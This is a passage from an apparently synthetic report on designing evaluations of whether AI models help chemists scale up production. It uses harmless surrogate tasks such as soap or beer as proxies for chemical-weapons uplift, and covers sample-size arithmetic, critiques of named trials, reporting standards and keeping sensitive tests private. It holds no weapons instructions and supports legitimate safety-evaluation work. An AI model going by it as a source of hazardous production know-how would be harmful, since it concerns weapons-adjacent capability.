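Cost is the main obstacle. Two models trained on identical data can differ by chance, so the researchers would need to train several pairs. They could probably afford this only with small models, which may be too weak to help anyone design a plant. If all the models failed every task, the researchers would learn nothing about larger ones.

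To reduce the cost, researchers could train an existing model further on engineering text, but it would already have learned some engineering, so they would be measuring the effect of adding more. They could also try the removable compartments that Anthropic tested for virology and other subjects, which would provide both versions from one training run if the method also works for process engineering.

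### Choosing harmless tasks

This experiment would use surrogate tasks, such as scaling up production of soap, beer or paint. Researchers should choose products that many companies make and that are safe to discuss openly, and tasks whose answers experienced engineers can grade. They should not choose a product because its manufacture resembles that of a toxic agent. The experiment would measure general engineering skill, so it doesn't need close matches, and a list of them would itself be sensitive.

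Using several unrelated products would make the result more reliable. A model might do well on beer because brewers write so much about it, and poorly on a product with fewer public guides.

How the designs are marked matters as much as the choice of product. Engineers with plant experience should check the designs without knowing which group produced them, and record whether participants noticed the model's mistakes. A professional-looking design with an undersized cooler would fail, even if a laboratory chemist would have approved it.

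### How many people it would take

Small studies can miss effects that matter. Researchers often plan for 80% power at the 5% level, which means that the study would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times in five, and would report an effect that doesn't exist one time in twenty. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in two groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

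(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 60%, this gives:

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385 people per group

The difference between the rates is squared, so a smaller effect takes many more people to detect.

| Success rates to compare | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
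| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 58% and 60% | About 9,500 |

Detecting the effect of engineering text in the invented results would take the most chemists, more than any study could realistically recruit. Trials with people are therefore suitable for measuring a model's total uplift, but not for detecting a small contribution from one part of its training data. To detect that, researchers would have to rely mainly on testing models without human participants, because models can attempt thousands of tasks cheaply. The tasks would have to be varied, because repeating the same few would reveal little about others.

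In the Amazon chemistry study, 45 people had the model from the start. A pass-or-fail study with 45 people in each group could reliably detect a rise in the pass rate from 50% to about 77%, but not a much smaller one. Gupta and colleagues used graded scores and a larger comparison group, which made their study more sensitive, but their statistical correction made it less so. Their finding of no material uplift in chemistry is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

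One person's score can greatly change the average in a very small study, as Reflection's trial shows. Twenty people without a science background spent five hours on a biological planning exercise, ten with Reflection's Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

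Reflection acknowledged that the difference between the two models was not statistically significant, but still concluded that neither gives novices material uplift in biology. The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody in it worked without a model. The task was also so hard that most people would have scored zero whatever tool they had. A better task is one that about half of people can complete with only a search engine, which leaves room for a model to make a difference.

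Three groups of 385 would need 1,155 people, which would take about 15,000 invitations at the Amazon study's recruitment rate. Qualified chemists are also harder to find and more expensive to hire than students. Researchers could need fewer people if they used graded scores, or if they gave each person several tasks and varied which tool they used for each. In the second design, they would have to randomise the order, or improvement from practice could be mistaken for uplift.

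### What harmless tasks can establish

A large and careful study of this kind could show whether a model makes a chemist better at planning ordinary production, and whether engineering text is part of the reason. Applying that result to chemical weapons would require further assumptions.

A positive result would not mean that the same chemist could produce a weapon in quantity, because participants would not have to hide, buy controlled materials or handle a lethal product, and probably would not have to build anything. Biology studies have found large gains on computer tasks and much smaller ones in the laboratory.

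A negative result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because ordinary products have good public guides and a model may add little to what people can find with a search engine. Including some harmless products that are poorly documented would help show whether a model adds more where public guidance is scarce.

Surrogate tasks also measure only what a model can do. A model that helps a brewer may refuse an openly harmful request, so a developer needs results from both surrogate tasks and refusal tests such as SoSBench.

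### Reporting the results and protecting the tests

Outsiders can't judge an evaluation unless they know how the developer ran it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard written with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria.

Several of the criteria would expose the gaps in current testing for scale-up. A developer has to name the kind of attacker it is worried about and explain why the test is relevant, which would be hard if the test were a virology exam and the attacker were a chemist trying to increase production. The developer also has to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before the test. Another criterion covers results under different conditions, such as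 with and without tools or safeguards. Comparing models trained on different data would extend this criterion.

The standard measures how well a developer describes a test, so a clear account of a bad test can score highly. Its first version covers question-based benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025. Those reports came out before the standard did, so they are better evidence of what developers used to leave out than of whether they will follow it.

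McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. The developer could also print a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as long as readers can still see how difficult the question is.

Export controls can hinder an evaluation even if nothing is published. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a developer that cannot compare its model with human experts because the test contains controlled knowledge. The developer would have to recruit only "US persons" and wait 6 to 12 months for approval. Another advantage of surrogate tasks is that a test about brewing, based on published information, would avoid most of these obstacles.

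Dividing the tests by sensitivity would make sense. Researchers could publish their surrogate tasks and marking methods, and keep some tasks private only so that developers can't train models on them. Any test closer to weapons work should stay with a government institute or laboratory that already has the legal authority and security to handle it. That body could run the test and give the developer the scores without the questions.

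The evaluation could also check how well the surrogates work by testing whether models that do well on ordinary production also do well on the sensitive tasks. Evaluators should publish only the overall result, because a breakdown by product would show which harmless industries are the closest match.
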